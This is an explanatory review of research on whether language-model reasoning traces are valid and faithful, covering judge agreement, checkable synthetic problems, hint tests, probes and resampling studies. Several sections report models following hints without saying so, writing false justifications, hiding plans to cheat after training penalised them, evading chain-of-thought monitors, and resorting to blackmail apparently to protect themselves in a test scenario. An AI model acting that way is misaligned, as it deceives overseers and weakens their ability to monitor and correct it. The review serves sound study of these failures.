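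Despite this improvement, kappa fell slightly, to 0.31, because both annotators now called most episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Im also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and rose from 0.32 to 0.60. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

An imprecise definition of an error can make good judges look unreliable. If the instructions for the mug solution ask only for "the error", one judge might name step 3, where the first mistake occurs, and another might name step 5 because step 4 corrects the earlier mistake. They would disagree even though both understood the solution. A researcher who finds this problem by reading the disagreements can add a rule for repaired errors and have both judges label the solutions again. If they then agree, the instructions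 caused the disagreement. If one judge still marks step 5 as correct, it has probably missed the misreading.

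## Is the reasoning behind a correct answer a valid derivation of it?

A correct answer can come from a bad argument, as in the mug solution that reached $740 by adding an invented delivery fee. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to check every step of many correct solutions, which is rarely possible when the solutions are written in ordinary prose.

Labellers often disagree about where an argument in prose fails. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), physicists marked the first false step in solutions to very hard physics questions, and two language models did the same after criticising each other's labels. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. Labellers can disagree because a sentence has several readings, a step omits a justification that the reader could supply, or a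 model tries out an idea without committing to it.

A program would apply the same rules every time, but it can't parse free prose. *VeryTrace* (2026) first uses a language model to translate the trace into a formal language, so an apparent error may come from the translation rather than the reasoning. In the puzzle study by Li and colleagues, which also uses a model to translate steps, the translations were right at least 89% of the time, so up to about one step in nine could be mistranslated.

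### A problem that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues avoided translation by using iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics problems. The solutions have a fixed format, and the generator records which quantities each step needs. One problem, slightly reworded, gives these facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
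- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
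5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The program checks that each step uses only names defined in earlier steps, that it uses exactly the quantities the problem calls for, that its arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Using the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands in step 4 would fail the second check, even though both are 21.

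The program doesn't check how a step combines its quantities. In one trace, a model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed, although its answer was 22 and the right answer was 20.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models from scratch with 124 million parameters, very small by current standards. The training problems needed up to 15 operations (the manatee problem needs five), and the main model was trained only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The researchers then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including problems longer than any in training.

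### Right answers, invalid traces

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Invalid traces among correct answers | Invalid traces among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 81% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 94% |

On problems of familiar length, almost every correct answer had a valid trace. On the longest problems, 750 of 2,376 correct answers had an invalid one. Just over half of these invalid traces (384) passed the surface checks: the program could parse them, they used only names they had defined, and their arithmetic was right. Finding the fault required comparing the trace with the problem, as with the misread price in the mug solution. Most of the others didn't parse, for example because one used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u.

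Nearly all of the 384 traces used a wrong quantity somewhere. In 234, the wrong quantity or the result happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, one problem required the number of cells in a cheetah's mitral valve, but the trace used the number in a different organ. The cheetah had zero mitral valves, so the product was zero either way.

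Such luck is much more common in arithmetic modulo 23, which has only 23 possible values and where zeros spread through multiplication. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The check also rejects swapping two quantities that the problem says are equal, which most teachers would accept. The 31.6% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary mathematics. The rise from 0.5% is more informative, because a developer who had checked only problems of familiar length would have had no warning of it.

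### Training on broken traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately spoiled traces, each paired with the correct final answer. For the swapped condition, they gave each problem a trace from an unrelated problem. For the shuffled conditions, they scrambled the words and symbols in the first part of each trace and left the remaining sentences intact. None of the traces these models wrote passed the check. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

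| Traces in the training data | 1–15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

In one example, the swapped model was asked how many bones a shark has. It wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings, then correctly answered 11. It scored 81.7% overall, lower than a model that wrote no trace. The swapped traces didn't help, since the model could solve short problems without them and did little better on long problems than always answering 0. A model can therefore write a well-formed trace that has nothing to do with how it solved the problem.

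The shuffled traces helped. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% without a trace. With 10% shuffled, it matched the model trained on valid traces. Two runs with the same valid traces differed by ten points on the longest problems, so small differences between these results are not meaningful. Shuffling 10% of sentences affected about 21% of the words and symbols, so most of each trace was still readable, and even the scrambled part contained the right names and numbers. Accuracy fell with more shuffling. The content of a trace therefore matters, but a trace can contain useful intermediate results without being an argument that a reader could check.

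A trace's style can also come from the model's training data, so a judge could be wrong to read a solution with no wasted steps as evidence of planning. On 15-operation problems, 99.9% of the main model's traces computed only what the question needed. After training on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% did. Puduppully and colleagues also kept the text of 20-operation problems but asked about a different quantity. The share of the main model's correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps were needed for the original question. This is some evidence of habit, though over 96% of the model's correct solutions to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps.

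### Mazes and questions about a text

Mazes allow a similar check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models on the logs of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. Each log records the cells the algorithm adds to its list of candidates and the cells it finishes processing. A program replays the model's log and rejects it at the first impossible operation, such as entering a wall. On familiar kinds of maze, the logs behind correct routes were valid 97.7% of the time for one model and 81.1% for another. In a separate test with longer searches than those in training, the share of valid logs behind correct routes fell to 51.8%.

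Some of that fall could come from length alone, because a single bad operation makes the whole log invalid. If a model got each operation right 99.95% of the time, only 61% of its 1,000-operation logs would be valid.

Swapped traces helped much more in mazes than in iGSM. One model found a correct route in 83.3% of familiar mazes after training on swapped traces, compared with 79.9% after training on correct traces and 10.0% without traces. But the benefit disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model. On a less familiar kind of maze, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with none. Irrelevant traces may help mainly when a model is trained from scratch.

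After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes, one model's accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's logs remained about 98% valid, so rewarding correct answers can make traces less valid but doesn't always.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested small pretrained models on questions about a text. One question asks who else a man worked for while he was at Haigazian University. The trace has to classify the relation between the two jobs ("during") and quote the relevant fact, and a program checks both. The researchers did not use a language model as a judge because they could not have separated its errors from those of the traces. Models gave a right answer with a wrong trace on 25.7% to 71.5% of problems, depending on the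 dataset.

Some of these traces were only partly wrong. In one example, the model wrongly classified the relation as "equal" but quoted the right fact and gave the right answer. Bhambri and colleagues also conclude from a statistical test that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent in models trained on incorrect traces. But the test only failed to detect a relationship, which isn't evidence that there is none.

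The traces that people find clearest may not be the best ones for training. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), three of four models were most accurate after training on the long, wandering traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, rather than on summaries of those traces, explanations of them, or short traces that a program had built to be correct. The researchers also had 100 people rate the traces, with 25 people assigned to each kind. People rated the R1 traces least interpretable, giving them 3.46 on a five-point scale for being easy to follow, compared with 4.84 for the program's traces. Length could explain most of this difference, and the researchers did not test whether readers could tell which traces were valid.

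### Do stronger models have the same problem?

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Researchers on both sides of the dispute told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) that negative findings about small open models may not apply to the newest models.

Yeadon and colleagues studied physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only two of these errors undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain frequency. The solution based its answer, "down", on a decrease in amplitude, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other 22 errors were in side remarks, in ideas that the model dropped or corrected, or in calculations that didn't affect the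 answer.

This is a much better record than the small models had on unfamiliar problems, but the standards differ. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a missing justification as an error. They also asked the models for solutions in numbered steps. These solutions may be tidier than the models' raw reasoning, which the developers don't publish.

None of these studies measures faithfulness, which would require experiments that change what determines the answer.

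### What a flaw in a failed trace explains

Suppose that 40 of 100 failed solutions to problems like the one about the mugs contain a multiplication slip, and so do 40 of 100 successful ones, perhaps because the model usually corrects itself. Then the slips don't explain why some solutions failed, even though they look like a cause if we examine only the failures. In *GRACE* (2026), which checks each step against a given text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that departed from the text still reached the right answer.

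Li and colleagues compared how often certain flaws occurred in Qwen3-8B's right and wrong solutions to puzzles, controlling for task and trace length. Deriving something that earlier results ruled out was associated with nearly three times the odds of a wrong answer. Deriving the same result twice had almost no association with wrong answers (an odds ratio of 0.98). Needlessly rechecking a result was associated with lower odds of a wrong answer (0.37), so training a model to stop rechecking might remove a habit that is more common in its correct solutions. These are only associations, since a hard puzzle could cause both the flaw and the wrong answer.

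In iGSM, answers with invalid traces are more likely to be wrong. On the longest problems, 68% of them were wrong, compared with 42% of all answers. A developer who read only the failures would find that 94% had invalid traces and might blame nearly all of them on faulty reasoning, without knowing that almost a third of the correct answers also had invalid traces.

Using a judge to make this comparison can bias it. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the correct answer along with each solution. Each judge flagged 86% to 99% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but on average only about 44% of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. The 44% figure is imprecise, and the errors in those 24 solutions were mostly minor. But if a flaw were equally common in both groups, judges with these detection rates would report it about twice as often in the solutions with wrong answers.

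## Does the trace mention what determined the answer?

To find out whether a trace mentions the cause of an answer, an experimenter has to control something that affects the answer, and the prompt is the easiest thing to control.

### The hint test

Suppose the mug problem is multiple choice, with $740 as option B and $640 as option C. An experimenter asks a model the question, and it picks B. The experimenter asks again, adding the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions the professor.

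The model might not mention the professor and might simply write "The mugs sell at $4 each" and arrive at $640. A judge would label this a question understanding error, and the developer would try to improve the model's reading skills, even though its real fault is deferring to professors.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, and found that the feature affected the answers but did not appear in the traces. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Anthropic, where they did the work, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.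 For a group of more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so experimenters need repeated runs without the hint to estimate how many changes the hint caused. Cases where the answer doesn't change are harder to interpret. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025), models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and many of these traces didn't mention the hint. The paper calls this hidden unfaithfulness, but a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that had no effect.

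*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint doesn't make a trace unfaithful, even if the hint changed the answer. Calling the trace unfaithful assumes that a model's computation could be written out as a neat step-by-step story. This objection to the label is fair, since a trace can leave out one cause and describe others correctly. But it is less relevant to diagnosing errors, because the omitted cause may be the one the developer needs to know about.

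Models from 2026 still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families on hard science questions that each model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. When given a simple hint toward a wrong option, every model chose that option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.5's raw reasoning, so the judge presumably read a summary, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.

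Following a hint and concealing it are separate tendencies, which *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* (2026) measures as susceptibility and acknowledgement. In Dhoot's tests, Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed them about as often as average. GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them only moderately often. All these rates also depend on what the classifier counts as a mention.

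### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

A reasoning model produces reasoning, which users may never see, and a visible answer, which may include an explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The study searched both texts for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

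| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Searching only the visible answers would therefore find a mention in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for the hidden reasoning. The share of cases with a mention only in the hidden reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

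In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that option A was correct, noted that the supplied answer key listed C, and decided to go with C. Its visible answer was just the letter. Young found that this pattern was the most common among the models with the largest gaps. A bare letter leaves out the hint along with every other reason, so much of the 55.4% reflects unexplained answers rather than misleading ones.

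Other visible answers did mislead. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek R1's hidden reasoning supported option B, but its visible answer gave the hinted option, D. The justification was that these patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. None of this appeared in the hidden reasoning. A judge that saw only the visible answer would assess this physiological claim, which had nothing to do with why the model chose D.

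The keyword search makes the exact shares uncertain. Words on Young's list such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent" can easily occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint, especially when it is thousands of words long. This could exaggerate the gap. The search also misses paraphrases, so the 11.8% of cases without a keyword include some where the model mentioned the hint in other words.

### Unfaithfulness without planted hints

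Hint tests are artificial, since ordinary prompts rarely contain a false answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2026) looked for hidden influences in ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. In one pair, the questions are whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The right answers are no and yes.

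Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the reversed question in 126 of 200. In one trace for the first question, it reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. In a trace for the reversed question, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. Someone who saw only the trace for the reversed question would probably attribute the answer to a mistake about geography. They would see the tendency to answer no only by comparing both questions.

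The study used 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model favoured across similar questions. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended thinking.

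The lowest rate may understate the problem. That version of Claude gave at least one response that was neither yes nor no on 27.1% of the questions, often because it said it lacked information. With a larger budget, it did so on only 6.5% of questions, and the share of flagged pairs rose slightly. However, some flagged pairs may not involve hidden bias. Changing the order of a question could lead a model to recall different facts, and in a typical model about half the flagged pairs differed only in the facts cited. In 18%, the model cited the same facts but argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain.

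Arcuschin and colleagues also found unacknowledged leaps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for *n* = 2, then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The conclusion was correct, but the solution contained no such examination. When asked in a separate conversation, the model agreed that the step was invalid. This shows that it could recognise the flaw, but not that it did so while writing.

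Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying sound ones. The reasoning applies to any judge. A false step in a trace is a reason to doubt the answer whether or not the step caused it, but a trace without false steps may still omit what determined the answer.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also compare the text with a model's internal activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations, made the model answer immediately, and had a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name the answer if the model had committed to one in writing.

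On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start of the trace, while the judge reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the judge's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek R1, the gap between these rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two question sets was weaker.

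In one example, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek R1 wrote anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the text reads as if the model were still deciding. But someone can suspect an answer at once and still have a good reason to check the alternatives. The judge was also told to name an answer only if the model had committed to one in the text, so it would be late to identify the answer of any writer who considers the options before stating a conclusion. The finding is a stronger objection to the narrower inference that the model settled on its answer at the step where it first wrote it.

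Changes of direction in the text were more informative. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations occurred at 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces, but at 2.0% in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Such a step is some evidence that the model was uncertain at some point, but it doesn't show when, because these steps did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

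In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal state already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two matched at 61.9% of steps on average. The models whose accuracy improved most with written reasoning often had the lowest match rates, which seems to conflict with the finding that harder questions produce more genuine reasoning.

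The measure may explain some of this conflict. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the match was 90% for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but only 19% for the one with 14 billion. The middle-sized model seems unlikely to reason so differently from the other two. On GPQA-Diamond, which both studies used, all nine models had a match of about 70% or more. A match in timing also does not show why the model favoured an answer.

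In some tasks, models do compute their answers as they write the trace. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion for multi-step arithmetic by examining the flow of information inside models.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. A judge would find this explanation valid, but it does not match the traced computation. However, the model gave the explanation after answering, so it is closer to the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings than to reasoning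 written on the way to an answer.

### When a task needs written reasoning

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so the trace need not mention it. If the model has to work out what a hint means, it may have to do some of that work in the text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, this time with a hint in the prompt. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

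METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake software log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing any reasoning. Among 21,272 traces with clues that the model couldn't work out this way, only three plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

This standard is easier to meet than the one in the original hint test. A trace passes if it shows the calculation, even if the model makes up a source for the numbers. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue in the trace, they did so unreliably, even when the clue was complex. The result is therefore better evidence that traces show what a model calculated than that they show where it got the numbers.

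METR then had another model, o3, read the questions and traces without the clues and decide whether each model had solved the problem itself. o3 identified 99.3% of the cases where a model used a clue and 96.2% of the cases where it didn't. It still identified about 99% of clue uses when the clue needed no working out.

This detection rate probably wouldn't hold in every setting. The questions were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper solution would have stood out. On an easier multiple-choice question, a model can often write a plausible argument for the hinted option. False alarms would also matter if clue use were rare. For example, if 1 run in 100 used a clue, about four out of five flags would be wrong. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the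 time. The prompt may have made the models mention clues more often, although the results held up when METR used prompts that moderately encouraged the models to hide their reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot repeated their experiment on the 11 models described earlier. One of the complex hints gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. With X as 23 and D as 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is C. With hints that required a calculation, models silently chose the hinted option at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose it without a hint. When they followed such a hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

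Dhoot notes that a low rate of silent following can also mean that a model couldn't work out the hint or chose not to use it. Models also differ in what they need to write down. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without written reasoning, while most of the others couldn't. A task that forces one model to show its work may therefore reveal little about a more capable one. Even so, models concealed their use of a hint in fewer than 30% of cases for every kind of hint in Dhoot's wider set, including kinds that they could work out silently. Because the models didn't need to write about those hints to use them, training could change how often they do so.

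OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

### Tasks where reading isn't enough

A judge might be able to infer something the model didn't state from subtle signs in the text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (Ivanova, Tyagi et al., 2026) tests this with nine tasks, including predicting what a model will do next and detecting whether someone has interfered with its reasoning. Human reviewers and judges with carefully tuned prompts often did no better than chance. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for a GPT-5.2 judge, so the results don't show how often judges fail in general.

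In one task, the judge reads part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model might stop in one run and carry on in another, so the researchers continued each partial trace 50 times and kept only those where at least 45 continuations had the same outcome.

Half of the test items had the answer "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "yes" on 93% to 100% of all items in most versions of the test. The score for this task is the share of "yes" items a judge gets right multiplied by the share of "no" items it gets right, so a coin flip scores 0.25 and a judge that always answers "yes" scores 0. Probes trained on Qwen's activations did much better. Given one "yes" item and one "no" item, they ranked the "yes" item higher more than 90% of the time, even when their training examples came from other subjects.

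A simple classifier that used only word frequencies in the text also did much better than GPT-5.2, so the trace contained useful information that the judge failed to use. The judge's mistakes can look the same when a trace omits a hint. Comparing the judge with a classifier trained on the same text can help distinguish the two problems.

No method was best on every task. Probes and word-frequency classifiers beat the judges on six of the nine tasks, but the judges were competitive or better on others. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where the researchers compared them. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so a newer judge might do better.

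### How training changes what models write

Reasoning text can also become less informative when developers train against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who measured shortcuts by having a judge read the traces would have seen a large improvement, but much of it would have come from the model no longer mentioning them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar effect from a deliberate penalty. When a model was penalised for writing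 about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the plans and still often cheated. The paper advises developers not to put strong training pressure on reasoning text.

Omissions can also arise without such a penalty. In another part of their work, Chen, Benton and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. According to Anthropic, the models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer.

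Rewarding Claude for correct answers on difficult mathematics and programming problems at first made it mention hints more often, by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to its starting rate. The rate then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, so more of the same training did not make the traces reliable.

These results make it risky to compare traces from before and after training. If a judge flags fewer faults in a new version of a model, the model may have fewer faults or may write about fewer of them. Checking the model's actions or answers for the same faults, without relying on the reasoning, can help show which is true.

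### Summaries in place of raw traces

Even if a model writes down everything relevant, the judge may receive only a company's summary of it. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers had used Gemini's raw reasoning to find where the model's logic went wrong, and that users called the removal of that reasoning a "massive regression".

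A summary can omit what a judge is looking for. A summary of the mug solution might read: "Of 168 mugs, 8 were broken, and the remaining 160 sold at $4 each." This keeps the misread price but omits the multiplication slip and its correction. A judge would then find no arithmetic errors, and a developer comparing this model with one that publishes its raw reasoning might wrongly conclude that the summarized model is better at arithmetic. A summary could also omit a passing mention of a hint, which would make a faithful trace look unfaithful.

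*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies all 697 traces that led to wrong answers, partly by whether the answer could be derived from the visible reasoning. The visible text rarely included a computation of the answer. Because some providers return a paraphrase of a hidden trace, the paper presents its categories as descriptions of the displayed text rather than of the model's internal computation.

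Researchers could measure how summarising changes a judge's labels by using open models, whose raw reasoning is available. A judge would label the raw traces, and then the same judge would label summaries of them. Comparing the labels would show which kinds of error tend to disappear from summaries, although a company's own summariser might remove different ones.

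## Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even if a trace omits nothing relevant and the judge receives all of it, a developer may still want to know which steps led the model to its answer. In the mug solution, the "Check" in step 4 sounds more important than the price in step 5, but whether it was depends on what the model would have done if those steps had been different. To find out, researchers have to alter the trace or make the model continue from different points in it.

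### Cutting traces short and corrupting them

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much a 175-billion-parameter model relied on its traces for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, asked the model to answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full trace.

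The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without a trace, the model already got 82% to 96% of the science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. A model can also rely on traces that barely improve its accuracy. On a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on the traces more than they did in any other set except algebra.

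In another test, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model used the altered sentence to calculate 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. The sets of questions ranked in almost the same order as in the first test.

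On seven of the eight sets, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the large model did. The same written argument can therefore affect one model's answer but not that of another model that could have answered without it.

### Letting the model continue

Forcing an immediate answer can hide the importance of a step whose effect comes later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and the other four digits take four binary digits each. The model starts towards 20, which is what four binary digits for every base-16 digit would give. In sentence 13 it begins converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gives 19. If the experimenters make the model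 answer right after sentence 13, it hasn't done the conversion yet, so the sentence seems to have had no effect.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore had the model continue to a final answer from each sentence, 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write something else. They compared the final answers, using only runs whose replacement sentence differed enough in meaning from the original. By this measure, the chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13.

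The method also changed which kinds of sentence looked important. Calculations ranked highest with forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked ranked highest with full continuations. The evidence comes from 20 traces by one model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the ranking may differ on problems that a model nearly always solves.

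A model can also restate the content of a removed sentence later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept resampling until that content no longer appeared anywhere later. It used a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. A reader would probably take sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" for the motive. These sentences were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them hardly changed how often the four models went on to blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

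The experiment by Macar and colleagues supports the conclusion that writing the statements about survival made little difference. It doesn't establish their broader suggestion that the statements are rationalisations, because removing them left the scenario that prompted them in place, and a model could act on a motive without writing it down.

The same study found that sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed a model's decisions much less than sentences of similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point. Models often ignored the inserted text or quickly overrode it. Tests that insert such text can therefore make a trace look less important than it is.

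### The advantage of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested directly whether judges can tell which steps matter. Their measure of importance comes from reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the problem and all the steps so far, and let *a* be the next step. The value *V*(*s*) is the probability that the model, continuing from *s*, reaches the answer that the original trace reached. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability once step *a* has been added. The advantage of the step is the difference:

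*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

If the original answer is wrong, a step with a high advantage led the model towards that wrong answer. Du and colleagues also calculated the advantage using the probability of the correct answer.

They estimated each probability by having the model continue 50 times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mug solution ends at $640 in 19 of the 50 continuations after step 3, 20 after step 4, and 48 after step 5. The advantage of step 4 is then 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02, and that of step 5 is 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56. Step 4 ("Check") would barely change the chance of reaching $640, while step 5, the plain sentence about the price, would raise it from 40% to 96%.

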